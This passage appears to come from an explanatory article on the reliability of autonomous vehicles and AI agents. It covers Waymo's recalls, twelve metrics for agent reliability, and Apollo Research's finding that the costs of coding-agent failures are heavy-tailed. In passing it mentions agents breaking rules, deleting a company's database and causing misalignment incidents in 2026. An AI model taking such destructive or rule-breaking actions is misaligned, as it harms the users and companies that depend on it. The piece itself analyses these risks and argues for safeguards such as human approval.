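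A similar problem returned in November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars separately drove into restricted construction zones and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of recalled cars as 4,488, the entire fleet, though another report puts it at 3,871.

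Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury linked to the closed-lane problem, and described the recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety. The problem has therefore added nothing to the injury figures so far. It also occurs on freeways, which the comparison with human drivers excludes.

Critics of relying on averages have two main arguments. The first is that people protect themselves by anticipating what others will do. Road workers behind a row of cones know that a drunk or distracted driver might come through, and they position barriers and lookouts accordingly. They have less idea of what might lead an autonomous vehicle to treat a closed lane as open. Rabanser and colleagues take a strong version of this view, holding that predictable failures are better than rarer, unpredictable ones. That can't be true at every failure rate, because ten predictable failures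 are better than one unpredictable failure only if people can use the predictions to avoid most of the harm.

The other argument is that cars running the same software share its faults. Suppose 1,000 cars encounter a new road sign design on the same day. If each has a human driver with a 1% chance of misreading it, about 10 will get it wrong, and more than 20 will do so on only about one such day in 600. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same software, which has a 1% chance of being unable to read the new design. The average is still 10 errors, but there are none on 99 days in 100 and 1,000 on the remaining day.

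A long record of safe driving is weak evidence against a fault shared across a fleet, because the conditions that trigger the fault may not have occurred yet. Waymo's cars had avoided 841 injury crashes by June. A shared fault that caused injury crashes in 19% of a fleet of 4,488 cars would cancel out that benefit.

Many autonomous cars would fail together only if something affected them all at once, such as a faulty update or a power cut that turned off every traffic light in a city. A closed freeway lane affects only the cars that drive there. After a few incidents, regulators could take all the autonomous cars off the freeways before most of them had encountered a closure. They could not do the same with every human driver who might misread one.

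One update can correct a fault shared by every car, which is an advantage over human drivers, but only if the update works. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and said that its corrected software had reached all of them by November 17. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after November 17.

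The available figures suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets they cover. The figures aren't enough to decide whether the cars should use freeways, or how seriously to take a failure shared across the fleet that has not yet hurt anyone. A regulator can accept that the cars are safer on average and still restrict them in a setting where they have repeatedly failed, as California did.

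### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Language-model agents have no equivalent of crashes per million miles, and developers usually report only how often an agent completes its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
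| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Coping with failed tools; with changes in data formats; with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Confidence matches the success rate; confidence separates successes from failures; a score combining both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the violations are |

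They tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks.

In newer models, stated confidence matched the success rate better and violations were less common, but consistency improved little. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Many handled a broken tool well yet did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. On the assistant tasks, newer models were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse.

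The way Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency may explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, as does one that succeeds in all five, while one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five therefore becomes more capable but loses nearly all of its consistency. The drop in score reflects a real loss of predictability, because users can predict the model better when it always fails. But low consistency can also be a stage on the way to reliable success.

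The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, so its findings may not hold for agents in general.

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether anyone checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews every change. The researchers consider the same agent unacceptable if it acts alone.

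The overall score leaves out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. The separate safety score has a similar weakness. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the most severe violations count as 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99. Because severity is capped, deleting a company's database also counts no more than any other violation in the highest category.

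### The costliest 1% of coding sessions

Severity matters because the damage from agents' mistakes is very uneven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes it as commonly heavy-tailed, meaning most failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic. In December 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research published measurements from 25,400 of its own sessions with coding agents. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, by Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, estimates that the costliest 10% of these sessions accounted for 57% of the total cost of the agents' mistakes, and the costliest 1% for 20%.

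The average session in the most expensive 1% therefore cost 20 times the overall average, and about 42 times the average for the cheapest 90%. If costs had followed an exponential distribution, in which very large values are very unlikely, the most expensive 10% of sessions would have accounted for only 33% of the total and the most expensive 1% for 5.6%.

Two other distributions, the Pareto and the cutoff Pareto, fit much better. In a Pareto distribution, the probability that a session costs more than x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. A cutoff Pareto distribution is similar up to a certain cost, beyond which the probability falls much faster.

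The choice between the two distributions matters little for the sessions already observed, but it matters a great deal for much larger numbers of sessions. The highest cost among N sessions is typically close to the cost that a fraction 1/N of all sessions exceed. In a Pareto distribution, this cost grows in proportion to N^(1/α). If α were 1.5, for example, 10,000 times as many sessions would raise the highest cost by a factor of 10,000^(2/3), or about 464. In an exponential distribution, the same increase, from 25,400 sessions to 254 million, would less than double it.

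Scheurer and colleagues project that in 10,000 times as many sessions as they observed, the worst session would typically cost about $10,000 with the cutoff and about $760,000 without it. Both distributions describe the observed sessions reasonably well. The difference comes almost entirely from sessions costlier than any in the data, so a better fit to ordinary sessions would not resolve it. Evidence about what limits the damage would help more. The damage is naturally limited when an agent can edit only a test copy of a program, but it may not be when the agent can delete customers' data or move money.

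### Fewer failures, more harm

Scheurer and colleagues note that developers report less frequent misbehaviour in recent models, and that AI agents nevertheless caused the most serious misalignment incidents so far in 2026. Both can be true, because training and testing mostly target common failures that do little harm. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a year. In the second year, developers eliminate 90% of the minor failures but none of the severe ones, and the company gives the agents access to more valuable systems, which doubles the cost of a severe failure:

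| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 10,000 at $10 each | 1,000 at $10 each |
| Severe failures | 10 at $50,000 each | 10 at $100,000 each |
| Total failures | 10,010 | 1,010 |
| Total cost | $600,000 | $1,010,000 |

The failure rate falls by 90%, but the total cost rises by 68%. Even if severe failures fell from 10 to 7, the total cost would rise, to $710,000 in the second year.

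Ordinary testing would make the second year look much better. A test of 10,000 sessions would find about 100 minor failures in the first year and about 10 in the second. In either year, it would have a 90% chance of finding no severe failures.

Wider use can also raise the total cost. If the company ran ten times as many sessions in the second year, it could expect 100 severe failures, costing $10 million in total. The benefits would probably grow too, so a higher total does not by itself make the agents a worse investment. But with a heavy tail, the worst failure is also likely to cost more as the number of sessions grows, and a company that could absorb a hundred losses of $100,000 might not survive one loss of $10 million.

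Engineers can reduce that risk without predicting which session will go wrong. They can cap what an agent may spend, keep backups it cannot reach, and require a person's approval before it deletes live data. Each measure limits the damage from one mistake, which brings the distribution of damage closer to the one with a cutoff.
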